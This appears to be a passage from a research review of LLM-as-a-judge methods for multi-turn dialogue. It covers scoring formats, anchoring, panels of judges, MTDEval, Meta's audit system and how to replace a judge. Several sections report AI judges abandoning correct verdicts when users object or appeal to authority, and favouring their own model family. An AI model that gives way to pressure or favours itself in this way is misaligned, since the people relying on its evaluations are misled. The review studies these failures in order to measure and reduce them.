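Opus 4.7 did worse on the original pairs than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts for it. One added hints about categories the model often confused, and another made it compare two or three candidate categories before choosing. A third combined this comparison with explicit decision rules. The last made the model first answer five diagnostic questions, such as whether the user's question was ambiguous. With each new prompt, Opus 4.7 was still less accurate than Sonnet 4.6 and its own predecessor, Opus 4.6, were with the original prompt.

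Tang and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't close a gap in capability and that evaluators should switch judges instead. That is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.7 lacked the ability. The model sets its own reasoning length, and it used only 549 tokens per pair on average, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,723. The researchers suspect that it reasoned too little. They left every judge's reasoning setting at its default, so the obvious next step would have been to raise Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 also rose to third place on its own dialogues, which suggests that it could do the task when the flaws were familiar.

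### Comparing conversations and scoring them singly

A judge that does well at comparing conversations isn't necessarily the best at scoring them one at a time, which MT-Bench-101 requires. On a sample of 100 pairs, Tang and colleagues had the same 21 judges score each conversation alone from 1 to 10, and counted the higher-scoring conversation as the judge's choice. The resulting ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from direct comparison. Chance probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because rankings based on a random tenth of the main results had a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

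The scores themselves are more informative. The scoring guide gives a flawless conversation a 10 and one with a moderate flaw a score from 4 to 6, so the gap should be at least four points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap was just over four points, but the three weakest judges averaged less than one, so they either detected little difference or gave it little weight. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on single-answer grading before using it for that purpose.

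### What a single planted flaw leaves out

The prompt for comparing two conversations states that one of them contains exactly one bad reply. Someone grading real conversations must first decide whether anything is wrong, and may find several faults that affect one another. The single-answer prompt included the question of whether the conversation had a flaw, but Tang and colleagues report only rankings and score gaps, so their results don't show how often judges wrongly report faults in good conversations.

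The dialogues are also synthetic, and each one is about a document that the judge can consult. A judge of the Porto conversation has no such document to consult about the stairs. The conversations may not be long, either. The assistant's replies have two to five sentences, and the example the paper prints in full has three turns. The paper gives no results by conversation length or by the position of the flaw, although the answer key includes the position and the calculation would need no new dialogues.

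Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied real faults in somewhat longer conversations. They tested an ordering agent that their company runs for a Singapore coffee brand, using simulated customers over five to nine turns. In one conversation, the customer realises she is allergic to dairy, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge has to remember what is in the cart to assess the agent's response.

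The company's LLM judge could score the agent only on understanding the request, brand voice, and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected faults. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. The judge detected the problems but had no suitable category for them, so anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the agent's tone needed improvement. Half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers found belonged to areas missing from the rubric, such as keeping track of the order and allergy safety.

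The title refers to an estimate that the system caught about a fifth of the problems people found. This is weak evidence of how well the judge spots problems, because the system didn't use the judge's scores to decide whether a conversation passed. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues also say that the judge catches faults within one turn better than faults that span several. They rate its detection only in words, from "medium" down to almost none, and the 114 notes suggest that it noticed more than their ratings imply.

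### Long conversations and early mistakes

A judge will probably miss more in a long conversation, but the direct evidence comes from a different task, finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong in a log of its actions. In *DeFA* (2026), the best method found the exact step in 45.8 per cent of logs with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2 per cent of those with 33 to 130. Longer logs also have more steps to choose from, so some of this drop would occur even if the model read every step equally well.

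*AgentProcessBench* (2026) separates the two problems better by also having models assess every step. On the longest quarter of its logs, accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than accuracy at assessing individual steps. One version of Gemini did much worse on these logs when it didn't use reasoning, but stayed fairly stable when it did. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found mixed results. With a small Qwen model, accuracy had no clear relationship with length on automatically generated logs, but the exact step was particularly hard to find in very long handmade logs.

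Dialogue may be easier or harder to judge than agent logs. Agent logs contain a lot of irrelevant output, but a remark about a wheelchair is easier to overlook than an error message. The decline that Laban and Hayashi found in tested models can't be used to estimate judge accuracy, because those models had to reply at every turn, while a judge usually reads the finished conversation at once. The effect of conversation length on the accuracy of dialogue judges is therefore unmeasured.

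The closest evidence on how the position of a flaw affects judges comes from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), in which judges decided whether an answer was correct after reading the reasoning behind it. Statements inserted at the beginning of the reasoning affected their verdicts more than statements inserted at the end. The researchers suggest that judges, like people, distrust everything that follows an early mistake. In a conversation, this effect could make a judge too harsh on later replies or just make early flaws easier to find.

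Both effects would be easy to test. An evaluator could take a Porto conversation with the wheelchair in the first message and the tower in the last reply, and add five, twenty or fifty harmless turns between them. The correct score for the last reply stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the judge. To test position, the evaluator could move a self-contained mistake, such as a wrong museum price, from an early turn to a late one. Each version needs a copy without the mistake, because a judge might become stricter as conversations get longer.

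### When earlier turns affect later scores

A good first reply might lead an LLM judge to score the second higher than it otherwise would. Two studies have found related effects, but neither tested successive turns of one dialogue.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examines how a model's verdicts change when it judges many separate items in one long chat, which saves money. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a new chat or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The model's most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about as on the rest. Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided verdicts in the chat made no difference.

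The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards "no", but the paper's formula implies a pull towards "yes". By that formula, "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common after a history of mostly "no", and "yes" became 5.3 points more common after a history of mostly "yes". In a follow-up with two models, both kinds of history also made "yes" more likely. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts can change later ones, but evaluators shouldn't assume that earlier verdicts make a judge stricter.

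*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an earlier score affects a judge. Eight models graded the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which was a random number below 4 and so contained no information about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a text's earlier failing score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. In more detailed tests, the exact value of the earlier score made comparatively little difference, so the judges may have reacted mainly to the fact that the text had failed before. The experiment used only failing scores, so it didn't test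 whether a high score would have made the judges more generous. The researchers tried a warning to ignore the information and step-by-step reasoning in one case, and neither reduced the effect.

MT-Bench-101 avoids both problems because GPT-4 grades each turn in a new prompt that contains no earlier scores. Grading a whole dialogue in one continuing chat is cheaper but doesn't avoid them. Even in a new prompt, the judge reads the earlier replies, and their quality might influence its score. This would affect all models similarly with a golden context, since they share the same history, but with a self-generated context, a model with a strong first reply could gain an undeserved advantage in later turns.

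One way to avoid this is to show the judge only the latest exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did so for mental-health conversations, and its average turn scores closely matched scores for whole conversations, but such a judge would miss the wheelchair. The paper leaves the effect of earlier context on a turn's score to later research, and that effect hasn't been measured for ordinary dialogue either.

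The topic-shift dialogues would suit such a test. An evaluator could put either a good or a bad film recommendation before the same question and answer about a keto breakfast. The film has nothing to do with breakfast, so the judge should give the answer the same score both times.

### Judges that give way to objections

Models that abandon correct answers when users object often also serve as judges. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether they hold to their answers more firmly when judging. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a different answer and its reasoning from another model. They presented this second answer either as the user's next message in the same conversation or alongside the first in a new prompt, where the model had to choose the more accurate of the two.

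The table shows how often each model gave up an answer that had been correct.

| Model | Objection as a follow-up | Both answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |

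Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation than in the side-by-side format, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 could be chance. GPT-4o mini gave way less often. On average, models abandoned 45 per cent of their correct answers in conversation and 31 per cent side by side. They also corrected more of their wrong answers in conversation, 66 per cent against 56, so the follow-up mostly made them more likely to change their answers. The side-by-side format was still better overall, but by much less than the first column suggests.

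Models were most easily persuaded when the user sounded confident but gave no reasons. When the user just wrote that the answer should be C, for example, models gave up 76 per cent of their correct answers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were answering questions with one right answer, so the rates may be quite different for current judges grading dialogue.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged judges after they had given a verdict. Repeating the evaluation changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, but arguing against the verdict changed 49 per cent, and appeals to authority changed 74 per cent. When the researchers chose which side to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, appeals to authority changed 31.7 per cent. This is a fairer test of persuasion, although some of the arguments must have supported the judge's original verdict. Both results suggest that a judge that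 gives consistent verdicts can still be easy to persuade.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), which tested how nine judges respond to objections, acknowledges that most judges in use give one verdict and probably never receive one. Objections become a problem when someone can appeal a verdict, such as a moderation decision, or when a developer questions a score in the same chat. It's safer to start a new prompt and present the original verdict and the objection side by side, without indicating who wrote which.

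A judge also reads any objections in the dialogue it is grading, such as the tennis fan's objection to the assistant in the self-affirmation task. None of these experiments measures whether such objections sway the judge. An evaluator could test this by having the judge grade the same defence of Djokovic's win twice, once after the user expresses mild doubt and once after the user claims to be a tennis journalist. The user's profession doesn't change who won in 2021, so a lower score the second time would suggest that the user's claimed expertise had swayed the judge.

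## Panels, trained evaluators and changes of judge

Benchmarks often stay in use longer than their judges, because companies withdraw old models and evaluators want better ones. When Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Qwen-72B-Chat as the judge for MT-Bench-101, the five best models kept their overall order, but some task scores changed by almost four points.

### Five models under two judges

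In each cell, the first score is from GPT-4 as judge and the second from Qwen-72B-Chat.

| Model | Overall | Mathematical reasoning | Proactive interaction | Content confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.86 / 8.75 | 7.15 / 8.25 | 6.64 / 8.51 | 9.98 / 8.85 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 8.10 / 8.60 | 4.07 / 7.77 | 6.39 / 8.42 | 9.34 / 8.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.99 / 8.49 | 4.48 / 7.34 | 6.32 / 8.17 | 9.87 / 8.87 |
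| Qwen-14B-Chat | 7.82 / 8.40 | 3.50 / 7.47 | 6.12 / 8.03 | 9.50 / 8.71 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.38 / 8.32 | 4.19 / 7.10 | 5.36 / 8.01 | 9.52 / 8.76 |

Qwen-72B-Chat mostly raised low scores and lowered high ones. Its 65 task scores all lie between 7.10 and 9.20, while GPT-4's range from 3.50 to 9.98. The maths scores are the most worrying, because the rubric gives incorrect answers 1–3. To average over 7, Qwen-72B-Chat must have given good marks to many replies that GPT-4 marked down. GPT-4's scores were already too high in the bookshelf example, so Qwen-72B-Chat's were probably much too high.

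The new judge also changes which abilities look weak. The five models average 7.12 on interactivity and 7.69 on adaptability with GPT-4 as judge, but 8.44 and 8.37 with Qwen-72B-Chat. A developer who saw only the Qwen scores would have no reason to work on interactivity first.

Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so the identical overall ranking is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the models kept the same order on only two of the thirteen individual tasks, self-affirmation and proactive interaction. In mathematical reasoning, Qwen-14B-Chat rose from last to third and Mixtral fell from third to last.

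An evaluator can therefore compare models graded by the same judge and expect a large overall lead to hold under a different judge. Scores, small gaps, and profiles of strengths and weaknesses aren't comparable across judges. If Mixtral had scored 4.19 in maths in January and 7.10 in June, a change of judge could explain the entire difference.

### Telling self-preference from a better answer

Bai and colleagues take the unchanged ranking as evidence that self-preference is a minor problem in their benchmark. A judge that gives its own replies high scores isn't necessarily biased, since the replies may be good. Qwen-72B-Chat also ranked GPT-4 first, so GPT-4 probably deserved first place, though self-preference could still have inflated its lead.

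With two judges and a model from each judge's family, an evaluator can separate quality from favouritism. Suppose judge A gives model A an 8 and model B a 6, while judge B gives both a 7. Let $d$ be the real difference in quality and $g$ the bonus each judge gives its own family. Then

$$d + g = 2, \qquad d - g = 0$$

so model A is one point better, and each judge adds one point for its own family. A judge that is simply stricter doesn't affect the result, because it lowers both of its scores equally.

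GPT-4's lead over Qwen-14B-Chat is 1.04 with one judge and 0.35 with the other, which gives a bonus of about 0.35. But the method assumes that both judges spread their scores equally widely, and these two don't. The gap between Yi-34B-Chat and Mixtral, which belong to neither judge's family, also shrank, to 39 per cent of its original size. GPT-4's lead over Qwen-14B-Chat shrank to a similar 34 per cent, but its lead over Yi-34B-Chat shrank to 20 per cent, which looks more like favouritism. With only two neutral models, we can't tell which comparison to trust, so the data neither prove self-preference nor rule it out.

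Larger studies have found different amounts of this favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for the quality of the replies, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly more lenient towards their own families across 7,489 decisions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect for any of three model families. Favouritism may also extend beyond a family, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study in which judges favoured models that functioned similarly to themselves. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee neutrality.

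### When a panel helps

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, by majority vote or by averaging. Suppose three judges are each right about 80 per cent of replies. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes are common to all three and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time. In the Porto conversation, a panel helps if one judge overlooks the wheelchair and the other two detect it, but not if all three lack the information that visitors have to climb stairs to the top of the Clérigos Tower.

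*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made panels popular. Its panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's kappa with human raters was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of models was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena's public voters. GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the voters ranked it fourth.

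The comparison with the panel was somewhat unfair to GPT-4. On the first set of questions, telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead. The panel was only slightly better than its best member on two sets, and slightly worse than Haiku alone on the third. None of the tests used long conversations, and all these judges are now out of date.

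Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth

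$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the main dataset and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can still be useful because an evaluator may not know in advance which judge will be best. Qwen3-32B led on the main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

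*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Model family, prompt style and training seed didn't fully explain the shared errors, so choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to prevent them. Neither study measured shared errors in long dialogues. An evaluator can measure them by counting how often the judges are wrong about the same replies in a human-labelled sample.

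### Three judges on long Chinese dialogues

The best evidence on panels for multi-turn dialogue comes from Hy-MultiTurn. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro check replies one requirement at a time, with the full dialogue in the prompt. Over 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.835. Much of this agreement probably comes from asking narrow questions, because it is easier to decide whether a list contains lilies than whether a reply deserves an 8 or a 9.

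The judges also ranked the 22 model configurations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98, and all three put GPT-5.5 first. Their scores were less stable, averaging 63.8 per cent from Qwen 3.6, 60.1 from DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 59.0 from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6's score varied most, from 67.7 when GPT-5.2 was the judge to 76.4 when Qwen 3.6 was. That 8.7-point difference is larger than the gap between first and seventh place in GPT-5.2's ranking.

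The order of the top models can also change between judges even when the correlation over 22 configurations is 0.98. When Qwen 3.6 was the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 tied for third place, but it came seventh with each of the other two judges. A developer choosing among the top seven would therefore get different rankings from different judges, although all three agree on which models are good and which are poor.

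The judges' average scores spanned 9.6 points on action suppression, the widest range, and 2.7 on object localization, the narrowest. A judge has to interpret more to decide whether a reply went too far by filling in a quarantine table than to check which plants the reply lists.

After accounting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, Ye and colleagues estimated that judges scored models from their own families 0.4 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges have little room for favouritism when they check specific requirements, so the result may not apply to a judge that scores general quality from 1 to 10. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect of one lenient judge. However, the agreement figures compare the judges only with one another, so human labels are needed to detect a mistake that all three share.

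### Training one evaluator on five judges

Running several large judges on every conversation is expensive. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead trained one small model, MTDEval, on the verdicts of five judges: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The judges compared about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, each with 2 to 10 turns. For each of ten qualities and for the whole dialogue, they chose A, B or "Fair", meaning a tie. Four other models had written the replies, so no judge graded its own text. The researchers kept the two sets of replies similar in length, showed each pair in both orders, and dropped pairs on which any judge was inconsistent. Dropping those pairs removes noise, but it probably also removes many close calls, which are the pairs an evaluator most needs help with.

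MTDEval uses an existing 8-billion-parameter model to turn a dialogue into a list of numbers, and a small trained layer to turn those into a quality score $f$. The probability that dialogue B is better than A depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{f(B) - f(A)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in each dialogue's quality. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

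Each judge $j$ has two reliability values. The first, $\alpha_j$, is the probability that it chooses B when B really is better, and $\beta_j$ is the probability that it chooses A when A is better. With $r_j = 1$ for a vote for B and $r_j = 0$ for a vote for A, the probability of all the votes on a pair is

$$L = P\prod_j \alpha_j^{r_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-r_j} + (1-P)\prod_j \beta_j^{1-r_j}(1-\beta_j)^{r_j}$$

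The first part covers the case where B is better, and the second the case where A is. Training ignores "Fair" votes and adjusts the scoring layer and the reliability values together to minimise $-\sum \log L$ over all pairs.

Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and votes for B, while two judges who are right 60 per cent of the time vote for A. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if B is better and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if A is better. B is therefore four times as likely as A to be the better dialogue, even though it lost the vote two to one.

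Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges err independently, which Kohli's results make doubtful. If five judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time all choose B, the formula puts the odds at 1,024 to 1. Those odds are much too high if all five chose B because they favour the same style. The training also uses no human labels for these pairs, so a shared preference can be counted as reliability.

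Tang and colleagues tested MTDEval on seven sets of human judgements, three with ratings of single dialogues and four with comparisons. The sets included MT-Bench, 2,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and 600 everyday dialogues between students and chatbots, rated by five researchers. MTDEval usually did better than other open evaluators. Its correlation with the MT-Bench ratings was 0.587, well below GPT-4o's 0.708, and on the everyday dialogues it was 0.662 to GPT-4o's 0.691. In comparisons without ties, MTDEval agreed with people on 81.29 per cent of the Chatbot Arena conversations and DeepSeek-R1 on 81.17 per cent. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, but MTDEval needs only 0.19 seconds per pair on two gaming graphics cards.

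The results by quality are more useful. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 300 pairs of everyday dialogues.

| Quality | MTDEval | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.33% | 85.67% | 76.67% |
| Logicality | 68.33% | 79.67% | 77.73% |
| Relevance | 67.67% | 85.67% | 80.67% |
| Interactivity | 52.33% | 59.00% | 62.00% |
| Conversationality | 79.00% | 58.67% | 61.00% |
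| Personalisation | 75.67% | 63.00% | 59.67% |
| Creativity | 74.67% | 67.67% | 64.00% |
| Emotionality | 66.33% | 54.00% | 57.67% |
| Informativeness | 74.67% | 67.67% | 70.00% |
| Safety | 97.67% | 92.00% | 97.00% |
| Average | 72.87% | 71.30% | 70.64% |

MTDEval has the highest average mainly because it is better at judging style. It is clearly worse than GPT-4o at judging accuracy, logic and relevance, which matter most for perceptivity and much of adaptability. It is weakest at judging interactivity. The judges' instructions define interactivity as managing the flow of the dialogue and encouraging the user to continue when appropriate, which is close to proactive interaction in MT-Bench-101.

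Training MTDEval on all five judges worked better than training it on any one of them, but leaving out the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, lowered accuracy in the comparisons by at most 1.59 percentage points. MTDEval returns a score without an explanation, so a developer can use it to sort thousands of conversations but needs another judge, or a person, to find out what went wrong.

### A judging system that runs continuously

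A company that monitors a live assistant has to keep its judges accurate while the assistant, its users and its information change. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses.

The system gives each conversation one of seven outcomes. Two are full and partial resolution, and two cover invalid and unfinished conversations that the agent handled well. The other three are failures caused by the agent, by missing business information, or by both. Unlike a single quality score, these categories show who should fix a failure. For example, when the agent fails to tell a customer whether a shop delivers to Porto, the shop has to add its delivery areas if it never supplied them, and Meta has to improve the agent if it had the list and ignored it.

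Separate judges check for faults such as invented facts, wrong actions and skipped procedures. They all use the same date-stamped store of product lists, policies and procedures as evidence, which prevents disagreements caused by one judge having an old price list. A fixed set of rules then combines their verdicts into an outcome. Changing those rules can change the reported failure rate even if the judges and conversations stay the same.

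Luo and Gao measure accuracy by net detection rate, which subtracts false alarms from correct detections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Mohammadi used the same subtraction for planted faults.

| Audit | Failures caused by the agent | Failures caused by missing information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
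| People working with the judges, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

When the judges were first audited, they had been in use for over a year. Each looked acceptable on its own, but together they detected the agent's failures no better than chance. The rules for combining verdicts may be partly responsible, because a conversation counts as a failure if any one of several judges flags it. If five judges each wrongly flag 10 per cent of good conversations, independently of one another, the system wrongly flags 41 per cent of them. Evaluators therefore need to test the combined verdict as well as each judge.

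To recalibrate the system, people label a sample of live conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts. When a person and a judge disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides on the label. More senior reviewers audit some of these decisions. A disagreement may lead Meta to correct a label, rewrite an unclear guideline or change a judge. On one agent, this process was right about task completion in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 75.6 per cent for judges alone and 67.9 per cent for people alone. On another, it was right in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 75.0 per cent for both judges alone and people alone.

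These results come from one company, without margins of error or a comparison group, so they can't show which change helped. In the ten weeks after the main study period, most measures barely changed, and the judges lost about two fifths of their earlier gain in detecting missing information. Later, the human labels matched all the audit labels. Luo and Gao rightly treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure human accuracy, not as proof that people made no errors.

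An unchanged judge can need recalibration too. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people, which can happen just because the conversations have changed. For example, a judge tuned on questions about delivery may do badly when the shop starts selling medicine. In the paper's experiments, repeatedly updating the judge's prompt could restore its performance, but the best method and timing depended on the judge and the budget.

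### How to replace a judge

A newer version of a judge isn't always stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on constructed examples, but on ordinary proposals the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. It could still distinguish good from bad when reviewing code, so evaluators need to test a new judge on the kind of material they plan to use it for. The following procedure adapts Zhang and Yang's checks to dialogue.

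1. **Keep a fixed test set.** Save conversations from every task and from several models, including good, bad and middling replies, together with human labels. Record the old judge's exact version, prompt and settings. Open-weight judges are easier to keep, which is one reason Bai and colleagues recommend Qwen-72B-Chat as an alternative to GPT-4.
2. **Score the set with both judges.** Use the same saved replies, so that any difference comes from the judges. Run each judge twice to see how much its scores vary anyway.
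3. **Look beyond the average.** Compare the spread of scores, the order of the models and the results for each task. In MT-Bench-101, replacing GPT-4 with Qwen-72B-Chat raised the five models' average in maths by 2.91 points and lowered it in content confusion by 0.85, so adding or subtracting one number couldn't have made the scores comparable.
4. **Check both judges against the human labels.** If they disagree, the old judge may be the one that is wrong. Check each model family separately for signs of favouritism.
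5. **Choose a remedy.** If the new judge is only more lenient or stricter, convert the old scores and test the conversion on conversations that weren't used to create it. If the order has changed, rescore the old replies. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, don't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls are enough to tell these cases apart, but they worked with proposals, and a benchmark with thirteen tasks may need more.
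6. **Restart any trend line that doesn't carry over.** Suppose 20 per cent of conversations contain a fault. The old judge detects 43 per cent of the faults and the new one 65 per cent, and both wrongly flag 10 per cent of good conversations. The reported fault rate rises from 16.6 to 21 per cent on the day of the switch, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the old replies are available, rescore them and redraw the whole line. Otherwise, start a new line and mark the date.
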